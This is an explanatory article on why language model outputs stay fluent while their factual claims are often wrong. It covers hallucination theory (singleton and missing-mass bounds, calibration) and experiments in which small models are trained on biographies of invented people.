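# Why fluent form and factual content come apart in language model outputs

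## Form, content and how a language model produces both

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next piece is, given the text so far, and then picks one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Their output is nearly always grammatical and in the form a reader expects, whether that is an encyclopedia entry, a reference list or a summary of a court case. The names, dates and findings in it are less reliable. For example, a model can produce a fluent, well-organized biography of a minor scientist that gets the birthplace, the university and the main discovery wrong.

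A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a model that has just processed "The study found that" might give a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

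These probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers train the model on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. It then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, to make that token less surprising, as measured by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. The result is a base model, which only continues text and may well follow a question with another question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers.

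The penalty −log *p* has the same formula for every token, so it is as large for a poor prediction of "was" as for an equally poor prediction of a birth year. It depends on truth only to the extent that the training text is true.

### A biography, word by word

*Form* is the wording, structure, tone and level of detail that make a text a typical example of its kind. *Factual content* consists of the claims in the text that someone could check against the world. A *genre template* is the pattern that texts of one kind share, with slots for names, dates, numbers and sources.

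This example assumes that everything in the following entry about Henrike Vasslund, an invented botanist, is true. A reader could reliably predict the words in bold only by knowing about Vasslund, but could predict the rest from the genre once given her name.

> Henrike Vasslund (**14 March 1887** – **2 November 1951**) was a **Swedish botanist** known for her work on **alpine mosses**. She was born in **Gävle** and studied at **Uppsala** University, where she received her doctorate in **1914**. From **1922** she taught at **Lund**, where she described **eleven** new species of the genus **Grimmia**.

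Of the 52 words, 17 are in bold. The others also make some claims, such as that she received a doctorate, but most of what they assert is true of nearly anyone with an entry like this, so a model that follows the conventions of the genre is unlikely to get it wrong.

The bold words also vary in how hard they are to guess. Nothing in the text favours 14 March over any other day of the year. "Uppsala" is easier, because "Swedish" and "1887" leave only a few universities, and "1914" has to fall a few decades after the birth. A model whose training text never mentioned Vasslund could still predict with high confidence what sort of word fills each slot, which is why its wrong answers look right. If the birth date were changed to 9 June 1891, Gävle to Malmö and 1914 to 1919, the entry would read just as well. The opposite failure is also easy to produce. "Vasslund botanist of Sweden, birth Gävle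 1887 March 14, doctor at Uppsala become 1914" gets every fact right but is ungrammatical.

A false but plausible output is a *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The answers included "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", each with a university and a year. Every title was plausible, but no model got the title or the year right. They also asked another model three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given as day and month and only if known. It produced 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, which fit the requested format but are wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. Those tests date from May 2025, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,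 2026) still describes the problem as present in state-of-the-art models.

Researchers use the word "hallucination" in different ways. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reserves it for confident errors, so a wrong date suitably hedged with "possibly" would not count.

### Scoring the two apart

Evaluators of machine translation long gave separate marks for fluency (how well the output reads in the target language) and adequacy (how much of the original's meaning it keeps). Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, made a similar split for text written from data. They broke facts of local Czech and Slovak interest into units of subject, relation and object, and also made altered and fictional versions. Nine models with downloadable weights then turned the units into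 sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with around 25,000 speakers in Germany. Another model, Kimi K3, marked each output from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the supplied facts and, separately, for fluency. Its instructions require full marks for fluency for a Czech sentence meaning that Prague is the highest mountain in Slovakia.

In Upper Sorbian, the two largest models averaged 4.85 for faithfulness but only 3.53 for fluency, a gap of 1.32 points compared with 0.54 in English. The models did better on content than on form, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about language models.

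The size of that gap is uncertain. None of the people who checked the automatic marks spoke Upper Sorbian (they relied on its closeness to Czech and Slovak), and Kimi K3 marked fluency about half a point lower than they did, though the difference varied by language. The fluency and faithfulness marks are also not fully independent, because an output in the wrong language scores 1 for faithfulness regardless of the facts it contains. This partly explains why the smallest models averaged only 1.43 in Upper Sorbian.

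Because the prompt contained the facts, the models could write faithful text without drawing on *parametric knowledge*, the facts that a model can produce from its weights alone. The model gpt-oss-120b averaged 4.96 for faithfulness across all four languages, but when Kochelka and colleagues had it sort the same inputs into true, altered and fictional, it was right only 54% of the time, against about 33% for blind guessing. In a case of the opposite kind, Llama 4 Scout received an input that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and wrote 1620, which is historically correct but unfaithful to the input.

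### Calibration and discrimination

If a model's confidence separated its false claims from its true ones, the model could omit or flag the false ones. Researchers therefore measure how confidence, a number attached to each answer, relates to accuracy. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy on average. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

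Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Suppose a model answers ten questions about birth dates, gets six right, and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence can't help a reader find the four errors.

Suppose another model also gets six of ten answers right, but gives 80% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 40% to the other five, of which two are right. It is perfectly calibrated too. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Withholding the five answers with 40% confidence would cut the error rate from 40% to 20%, but would also withhold two of the six right answers.

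Real models are not much better than this one. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that AUROC mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. A developer who will not accept that loss gets an assistant that answers nearly everything, and its wrong dates have the same form as its right ones, including the assured tone.

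### Form and meaning, formal and functional competence

The distinction between form and factual content is related to one that Bender and Koller (2020) draw in *Climbing towards NLU* between form, any observable realization of language, and meaning, the relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets, because the training signal does not contain it. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns, from statistical patterns alone, to reply as one of the islanders would. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what the words stand for.

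The main reply is that this argument assumes, rather than shows, that meaning depends on reference to objects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that "justice" does not refer to an object, and that a postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online. Something is a stamp because of its relation to payment, letters and delivery, and text provides a lot of information about such relations. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, question whether reference is missing. A student who has read only a single false sentence about the logician Peano still refers to him when repeating it, because the history of the name leads back to him. The same may be true of a model's output. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of language-technology researchers agreed that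 a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

This dispute matters less for factual errors than one might expect. Bender and Koller themselves distinguish communicative intent from truth, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. Text can also supply a fact such as a birthplace. After enough telegrams, the octopus could correctly report that one islander came from Gävle without knowing what a town is.

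In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, from functional competence, the use of language in the world, which includes factual knowledge. They base this distinction on neurological evidence. People with severe aphasia can lose almost all language and still play chess or do arithmetic, while people with semantic dementia can still speak but may struggle with facts such as pumpkins being orange. They argue that word prediction has given models near-human formal competence in English but only patchy functional competence, and that false statements are unsurprising from a system trained to produce plausible continuations. They suggest that models, like brains, may need separate machinery for the two, but concede that text contains so much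 information about the world that a model could in principle acquire much of functional competence from it.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for that separate machinery. In each of five base models they searched for circuits, small parts of the network that can do a task by themselves, here with at least 85% of the full model's performance. Five tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were functional. They measured overlap as the connections that two circuits share, divided by all the connections in either. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one, which does not look like a single module for form. Running one task's circuit on another task gave some support to the idea of separation, because circuits did better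 on other tasks of the same type than on tasks of the other type. The study tested factual recall only on countries and their capitals, which are very well documented, so we can learn little from it about recall for people like Vasslund.

Formal competence in this sense is also narrower than form. For example, the convention of putting the dates in brackets after the name in a biography is part of form, but it is neither a rule of English grammar nor a fact about Vasslund.

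### One process or two

A model may learn form and facts separately, at different times or in different parts of the network, so that training can improve one without changing the other. Or it may learn both in the same way, by predicting the next token, and learn form better because it sees more examples of it. Every biography in the training text shows where the birth date goes, while Vasslund's birth date might appear on one page.

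OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a company article on the work by Kalai and colleagues, favours the second explanation. Pretrained models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket unclosed, and the article attributes the difference between these errors and factual ones to spelling following patterns that facts such as a stranger's birthday lack. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for facts without such patterns. The Upper Sorbian result also fits this explanation, because examples of form are scarce in that case.

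Even with a single training objective, a network could store form and facts in different places. Post-training could also improve form more than factual accuracy, for instance if raters reward polished writing more readily than accurate writing. It is therefore unclear whether a model learns form and facts separately, or through one process that gets far more examples of form.

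## What statistical theory predicts

### The cost of a birthday

With logarithms to base 2, the training penalty −log *p* is measured in bits. It is one bit for a token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 and two bits for a probability of 1/4. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* that anyone who has the model can encode a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on that text, so training a model to predict well amounts to training it to compress.

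Suppose a model has learned that a day and a month follow the name in a biography, but has no information about when Henrike Vasslund was born. If births are evenly spread over the year, its best prediction gives each day a probability of 1/365, for a loss of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A model that had stored the date would have almost no loss. Storing the date therefore reduces the loss by about 8.5 bits each time a text gives Vasslund's birthday, and doesn't reduce it anywhere else. If only one page gives the birthday, the total reduction over the whole training corpus is about 8.5 bits.

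A language model that learns the usual pattern of a biography (name, dates, nationality and occupation) needs fewer bits to encode each one. If the pattern saves 50 bits per biography (an invented but modest figure) and the corpus contains a million biographies, the total is 50 million bits. The model would have to memorize about 5.9 million birthdays that appear once each to save as much, at about 8.5 bits per birthday.

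Memorizing also uses up capacity. A model needs at least 8.5 bits to store a date, plus more to link the date to a person, so storing a birthday that appears once takes at least as many bits as it removes from the total training loss. If the birthday appears a thousand times, the same storage removes 8,500 bits. Training does not penalize storage directly, but a model has a fixed number of weights, and its loss falls furthest if they store the facts that recur most.

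The same arithmetic explains why a model confidently states a wrong date. Assigning a probability of 1/365 to each day is the best possible prediction, but a program that draws a date from those probabilities will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Leaving the date out would not lower the loss either, because biographies in the training text nearly always include one.

### The Syntax-Knowledge model

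Pan and colleagues turn this reasoning into a mathematical model of how text is generated. In their Syntax-Knowledge model, every sentence combines a piece of knowledge with a syntactic element. For example, the knowledge that Alice was born on January 1, 2000 can be combined with the template "[Subject] was born on [Date]" or "[Subject] entered the world on [Date]". The kind of fact limits the choice of template, so an animal's birth would call for a different one. "Syntax" here includes templates and choice of wording, so it is closer to form in general than to grammar.

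The templates have a fixed number of parameters however much text there is, but new facts keep appearing as the text grows, and some facts are far more common than others. Pan and colleagues derive this pattern from a standard random process in which customers enter a restaurant one by one. Each table is a cluster of knowledge, and each customer who sits there is a mention of it. If *K* tables are occupied, the *n*-th customer joins table *k*, which already has *N*ₖ customers, with probability (*N*ₖ − α)/(*n* − 1 + β), and starts a new table with probability (β + α*K*)/(*n* − 1 + β). Busy tables attract more customers, and new tables keep appearing at a declining rate. In the long run, the probability of the *i*-th most common cluster is proportional to *i*^(−1/α), where α is between 0 and 1.

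Their main theorem concerns the best possible learner, and how far its loss exceeds the minimum that would remain even if it knew the source of the text perfectly. After *N* sentences the average excess per sentence is at most of the order of

> *d*ₖ/*N*^(1−α) + *n*ₛ*d*ₛ/*N*

where *d*ₖ and *d*ₛ are the numbers of parameters that describe a knowledge cluster and a template, *n*ₛ is the number of templates, and logarithmic factors are left out. The template term shrinks much faster. From models that they trained on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text, Pan and colleagues estimate that the frequencies of facts follow a power law with an exponent between 1.35 and 1.5. At 1.5, α is 2/3, so a thousand times more text would shrink the template term a thousandfold and the knowledge term only tenfold.

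Another theorem predicts that a model making the best use of limited memory will store the most common facts and none below some cutoff frequency, even if those facts occur many times in the training text. Experiments showed such a cutoff in models trained on synthetic biographies, where some people were mentioned far more often than others. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently got facts wrong if they occurred fewer than 508 times in the data, however many times training went through it. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu behaved similarly on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. Small models failed on the rarer facts, and larger models could answer questions about some of these. For this test, Pan and colleagues used the popularity of each answer as a stand-in for the fact's frequency in the training text, which they did not count.

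The cutoff is more informative than the result that form is learned before facts, which depends a good deal on the assumptions. A learner can estimate any fixed set of parameters at a rate of about 1/*N*, and Pan and colleagues assumed a fixed set for the templates and an endless one for the facts. That division describes English biographies reasonably well, but form has rare cases too, such as the grammar of Upper Sorbian or the layout of an obscure kind of legal document, and the model does not include them.

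### Missing mass

The model lacked the capacity to store the facts below Pan and colleagues' cutoff, even though they were in the training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) consider facts missing from the training text. They show that even if everything in that text is true and capacity is unlimited, a base model will produce false statements at a rate that depends on how much the text leaves out.

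Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, each giving a person and the correct date. Of these mentions, 200 are singletons, meaning that the birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. The other 800 cover 50 well-known people. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next mention from the same source will give a birthday that isn't in the corpus. No one can observe it directly, but in 1953 I. J. Good published a way to estimate it from the corpus alone, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

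If we remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random, it is new relative to the other 999 only if it is a singleton, which has a probability of 200/1,000. If the mentions are independent draws from one source, the next mention is statistically like the removed one, so it also has about a 20% chance of being new.

If person *i* is drawn with probability *p*ᵢ each time, the chance that the person appears exactly once in *n* draws is *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1). Summing this over all people and dividing by *n* gives the expected share of singletons, Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1). This equals the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 draws, since (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n*−1) is the chance that person *i* has not yet appeared.

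The 20% is a share of mentions, not people. In this corpus, 200 of the 250 people, or 80%, appear only once. The distinction is easy to miss because Kalai and colleagues write of 20% of birthday facts appearing once in their summary, but their formal definition of the singleton rate divides by the number of training examples.

Kalai and Vempala link missing mass to hallucination by assuming that the model is calibrated. In their sense, a model is calibrated if, among all the statements it produces with a given probability, the average frequency in the source equals that probability. This kind of calibration concerns how often the model writes a statement, not how confident it is in an answer.

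Because 20% of the source's statements give birthdays that are not in the corpus, a calibrated model must produce statements outside the corpus at least about 20% of the time. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and each person whose birthday is missing has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. A model could avoid these false statements by giving unseen birthdays zero probability, but it would predict terribly because its log loss, −log 0, would be infinite on one mention in five.

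The formal bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

> hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3*e*^(−*s*)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *s* measures how rare true statements are, with at most *e*^(−*s*) of them for every false one. At 99% confidence, the last term is 0.196 for the toy corpus, which cancels almost all of the 20%, but it drops to 0.006 for a million documents. The term in *s* is larger. It is 0.82 when there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so at 99% confidence this version of the bound is uninformative for bare birthdays.

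The statistical argument works better for statements with many parts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. Changing the person, food, place, day or reason almost certainly makes the sentence false, so false versions vastly outnumber true ones. A good predictor should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna", which is useful in a phone keyboard, but the same model makes up events like this lunch when it writes freely.

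Kalai and Vempala also show that no general bound could be much higher. Their example is an artificial program that would be useless as a language model. It memorizes the corpus, repeats facts from it 80% of the time in a case like this one, and otherwise picks at random from all the statements that are not in the corpus. With high probability, the program is close to calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

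The argument doesn't explain why models invent titles of papers and books, a well-known kind of hallucination. Real titles tend to appear many times, in reference lists, indexes and their authors' CVs, so few should be singletons, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make up titles. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, as one would expect from Pan and colleagues' cutoff. The wrong titles that chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation may have the same cause.

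### Generating a statement and judging one

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* generalizes the bound by comparing producing true statements with recognizing them. Kalai and colleagues start with a set of plausible strings, each either valid (*V*) or an error (*E*). They imagine a test of labeling strings as valid or not. Half the strings in the test come from the training distribution, which contains only valid strings, and half are errors picked at random.

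Any language model can take this test. Label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise label it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that

> error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when labelling − |*V*|/|*E*| − miscalibration

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose a share *q* of the errors are wrongly labelled valid. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they make up at least a share *q* of its output. Suppose also that valid strings making up a share *r* of the training text are wrongly labelled errors. If the model is calibrated, strings with a probability of 1/|*E*| or less make up the same share *r* of its output. Valid strings can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that output, and the rest must be errors. The model's overall error rate is therefore at least *q*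 + *r* − |*V*|/|*E*|. The bound has a factor of 2 because half the test items are errors and half are valid, which makes the labelling error rate (*q* + *r*)/2.

The same bound applies to form and facts but gives different results for each. Learning to tell "Greetings. How can I help?" from "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is easy, so the labelling error is close to zero and the bound does not force any spelling mistakes. For the birthday of someone who isn't in the training text, no method of labelling does much better than a coin toss, so the labelling error is close to 1/2 and the error rate when generating must be close to 1. The bound sets only a minimum error rate, so a low labelling error does not guarantee correct spelling.

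A model makes errors of form when it is too simple for the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s, which predict each word from the two before it. A trigram model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because it uses only the words "out of" in both cases. If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only options and the two prompts are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, no matter how much text it was trained on. Current models use a larger context and have no such difficulty with pronouns, but a larger context doesn't help a model produce a birthday that was missing from its training text.

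For facts of that kind Kalai and colleagues prove a tighter version of the singleton bound, one that allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99% over the facts and the *N* training examples,

> error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − miscalibration

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. For birthdays it is 364, so the term that ruined the earlier bound shrinks to 0.005. The term in *N* is still large for small corpora. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must make errors at least 18.9% of the time.

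They also prove that an efficient algorithm exists which is perfectly calibrated and, again with 99% probability, has an error rate of at most

> singleton rate − singleton rate/(|*E*| + 1) + 13/√*N*

(Here |*E*| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question.) In the same example, this comes to just under 20.0%. The singleton rate is therefore close to the exact answer for this idealized problem, not just a lower bound that real error rates might exceed by any amount.

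### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that every statement in the training text is true. Real text contains errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to make models generate more false statements.

The bounds also assume that facts are more arbitrary than most are. In the 2025 version, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption. Vasslund's university does not, since a model that guesses it from the rest of her entry will sometimes be right. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts with even a mild pattern. They add that real documents, which contain several facts each, might allow a lower hallucination rate than their theoretical model does. The bounds do not apply to facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than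 120,523. A model can get these right without having seen them.

It is also unclear how many facts are singletons in a corpus drawn from much of the web. Kalai and Vempala mention the minutes of public meetings as a likely source. They also point out that in data with a power-law distribution, the share of items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the dataset grows.

The results apply to base models on the assumption that these models are calibrated, which Kalai and colleagues argue follows from the training loss. Their measure of miscalibration is the difference between *a*, the share of the training text to which the model gives a probability above the threshold 1/|*E*|, and *b*, the share of the model's own output above that threshold. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a factor *s*, then rescale all probabilities so that they sum to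 1. At *s* = 1, the loss changes with *s* at the rate *b* − *a*. If *a* and *b* differ, a small change in *s* would reduce the loss, so training has not finished. This holds for any model flexible enough to make that adjustment, as large networks presumably are.

An uncalibrated model can avoid the bound. For example, a model that always outputs "I don't know" never produces a false statement. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful one that answers what it can from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Both are poor models of the training text, because people mostly wrote about things they knew. The text does contain some admissions of ignorance, which a calibrated model reproduces as often as people wrote them, but these reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge, which differ from the gaps in the model's information.

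Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models, because post-training can teach a model to abstain, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam fit this account, since the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained one was less so. Kalai and Vempala note, however, that a multiple-choice exam doesn't test calibration in free writing. Kalai and colleagues think assistants keep guessing after post-training because of how developers score them.

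### Adding miscalibration on purpose

The lower bound on a model's hallucination rate falls as the model becomes less calibrated. The actual rate may not fall, because it can stay above the bound. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether the actual rate falls in practice.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. The facts were lists of six items from a film database: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They controlled the share of singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, by repeating some facts more than others. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope is half of what a perfectly calibrated model would show, but miscalibration also rose with the share of singletons,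 so the bound still held.

They then gave extra weight to a small part of the training data, which made the models overconfident about those facts without changing the share of singletons. Extra weight on 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases. The effect disappeared when they gave extra weight to all the examples, as expected, because this restored the original proportions.

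The next experiments used real but small, old language models. Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each giving a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer, using one of four templates. They fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models on samples with different shares of singletons. In one run with T5-Small, 27.65% of the examples were singletons. They trained normally for two thirds of the time, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%.

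The effect of timing differed between models. Extra weight at the start of training did not change the final hallucination rate of the T5 models. In the GPT-2 models, extra weight at the start reduced hallucination by 8–10%, while extra weight at the end increased it. Most current chatbots share the basic design of GPT-2, so the 8–10% reduction is the more relevant figure for them. Since extra weight at the end helped T5 but harmed GPT-2, miscalibration cannot protect a model by itself, and the effect depends on which statements gain probability and which lose it.

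Another reason for caution about the 40% is that Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models wrote without a prompt. They separately measured how often the models made factual errors when completing sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is". In the T5-Small run, these completion errors stayed at about the same level after the change, whereas with ordinary training they kept falling slowly. Miao and Kearns suggest that the extra weight shifts probability towards facts the model has learned with high confidence. Such a model writes more often about people it has good information on, but is no more accurate when someone asks it about Vasslund.

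### Statements outside the training data

The argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies to calibrated models, which leaves open whether a badly calibrated model could avoid hallucinating. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within the same framework it generally could not. Hallucination depends instead on whether the model ever goes beyond its training data, which they call innovation. They define the innovation rate as the total probability that a model gives to statements not in the training data.

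All the training statements are true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate, meaning that it gives some probability to a statement missing from the training data. A model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability. Suppose at most *K* statements are true and |*U*| statements are missing from the training data. The framework assumes that, given the data, every missing statement is equally likely to be true, so each is true with probability at most *K*/|*U*|. A model that innovates therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|.

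Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

> hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(δ|*U*|))

If a million people have one birthday each and few of those birthdays are in the training data, *K*/|*U*| is about 1/364. With 90% confidence, at least 97% of what the model produces beyond its training data is then false, whether or not the model is calibrated. This also suggests that where the extra weight worked in Miao and Kearns's study, it may have done so by making the models repeat their training data more often.

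Das and Srivastava's new bounds also do not depend on the size of the training corpus, even without assuming that all missing statements have the same expected frequency. Without that assumption, Kalai and Vempala's older bound contains an error term that grows with the number of training documents. In the birthday example, this term would make the bound uninformative after a few hundred documents, which might suggest that enough data could eliminate hallucination.

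Restating the bound in terms of missing mass instead of innovation makes it much weaker, because the missing mass is divided by *K* + 1. With a million true statements, a missing mass of 20% guarantees a hallucination rate of at least about 0.00002%. This shows that the rate cannot be zero, but the older bounds are far more useful for estimating its size wherever their assumptions hold.

Their experiments are of limited help in understanding factual errors. When they repeated Miao and Kearns's set-up with simple models that predict each word from the few before it, every statement outside the training data was false, so the innovation and hallucination rates were identical. They expected this because the data had no patterns. They then trained similar models on 2,350 short customer reviews and had human and AI judges decide which outputs were hallucinations. The innovation rate again tracked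 the hallucination rate closely. However, the AI judges were asked whether the text was a review, and the human judges were asked whether it could be one. These questions test whether a text has the form of a review, so a fluent review of a restaurant that never existed would pass.

The framework also defines truth narrowly. A statement counts as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training text, so by this definition a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia. Real models constantly produce new, true sentences by rephrasing, calculating or drawing conclusions. The framework rules this out by assuming that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. That assumption suits facts such as birthdays, but equating innovation with hallucination is too strong for most other uses of a language model. Das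 and Srivastava themselves note that feedback on whether outputs are true may reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

### Frequency, pattern and storage

These bounds do not depend on a model's internal structure. Kalai and Vempala's theorem and its 2025 version both hold for any algorithm that turns training documents into a probability distribution over text. The same minimum error rate applies whether a network stores facts and templates separately or together, so factual errors in fluent text are not evidence of separate storage. The Syntax-Knowledge model is not evidence of it either, because it separates syntax from knowledge only in the hypothetical source of the text. Pan and colleagues do not say how a network trained on that text would be organized internally.

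The theory explains why models get facts wrong much more often than form, and the same explanation covers both. A model can get something right if the training text contains a pattern to learn it from or repeats it often enough. English spelling and the layout of a biography meet both conditions. Einstein's birthday follows no pattern but is repeated often, and Kalai and colleagues observe that large models seldom get such facts wrong. Vasslund's birthday follows no pattern and appears too rarely for a model to learn it.

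## Models trained from scratch: when form and facts are learned

Nobody can list every web page that mentions a given fact, so it is hard to tell when a commercial model learned it, or from which pages. Researchers therefore train small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, which lets them control every sentence in the training text.

### Invented people and the "no knowledge" baseline

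In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave each invented person a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. They drew the values independently from fixed lists, such as 200 universities and 100 majors, so a model could not infer one fact from another.

Each attribute had 25 sentence templates, such as "[Name] holds a degree in [Major]". A biography consisted of six filled-in templates in random order. Every template gave the name and indicated the attribute before the value, so a model that had learned the person's attributes could predict the value perfectly. For each person, Zucchet and colleagues kept five templates per attribute out of training and used them for testing, so a model that had only memorized sentences would fail.

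They measured the loss on the attribute values alone. By the same calculation as for an unknown birthday, a model that knows the list of universities but nothing about the person has an average loss of at least log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The average of these losses over the six attributes is the "no knowledge" baseline. A model can get a loss below this baseline only by learning something about particular people.

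The standard model had eight layers and 44 million weights, not counting the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. It trained for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each. In a population of 64,000, each person appeared about 32 times.

### Three phases

The loss fell to the baseline in a very short first phase. The model now put a university where one belonged and gave each university roughly the right overall probability, but it could not predict who had studied where. The loss then plateaued at the baseline for a long second phase. In the third phase, the loss fell below the baseline as the model learned facts about individuals.

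Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of people from 4,000 to 256,000, and the plateau lengthened almost in proportion. In a larger population each person comes up less often, and a model needs several biographies of the same person before it can detect that a particular name goes with a particular university. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million weights, and in a network that processes text without attention.

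Limited storage capacity does not explain the plateau. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, 44 million weights could store about 88 million bits, while the six attributes of 64,000 people require fewer than 4 million.

### What forms during the plateau

A network uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Its attention pattern is the share of attention that each earlier token receives. To recall a person's university, the network has to move information from the name to the position just before the university. Earlier studies of trained models suggest that recall takes three steps. The network first combines the parts of the name. It then retrieves information about the person from its feed-forward layers, which process each position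 separately and work somewhat like a table of keys and values. Finally, attention in a late layer picks out the requested attribute.

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the plateau lasts until this last step is in place. Before then, when the model predicts the wrong university, the correction spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name.

They tested this by training a reference model and saving copies of it during training. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but made the new model use the attention patterns of one saved copy throughout. When that copy came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau worked better than earlier ones.

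Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 slowed the learning of facts and were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage the model attended mostly to the words that indicate the attribute, such as "degree in", and little to the name. This is enough to choose the right kind of word for the slot, but not to learn which word goes with which name. Attention to the name then rose during the plateau.

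### Unequal frequencies

In real text, some people appear far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the frequency of the *i*-th person proportional to *i*^(−α), where α = 0 means equal frequencies. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. Seeing a few people often apparently helps the network develop its recall mechanism sooner, and it can then use that mechanism for everyone else. Larger values of α lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted to the most frequent people.

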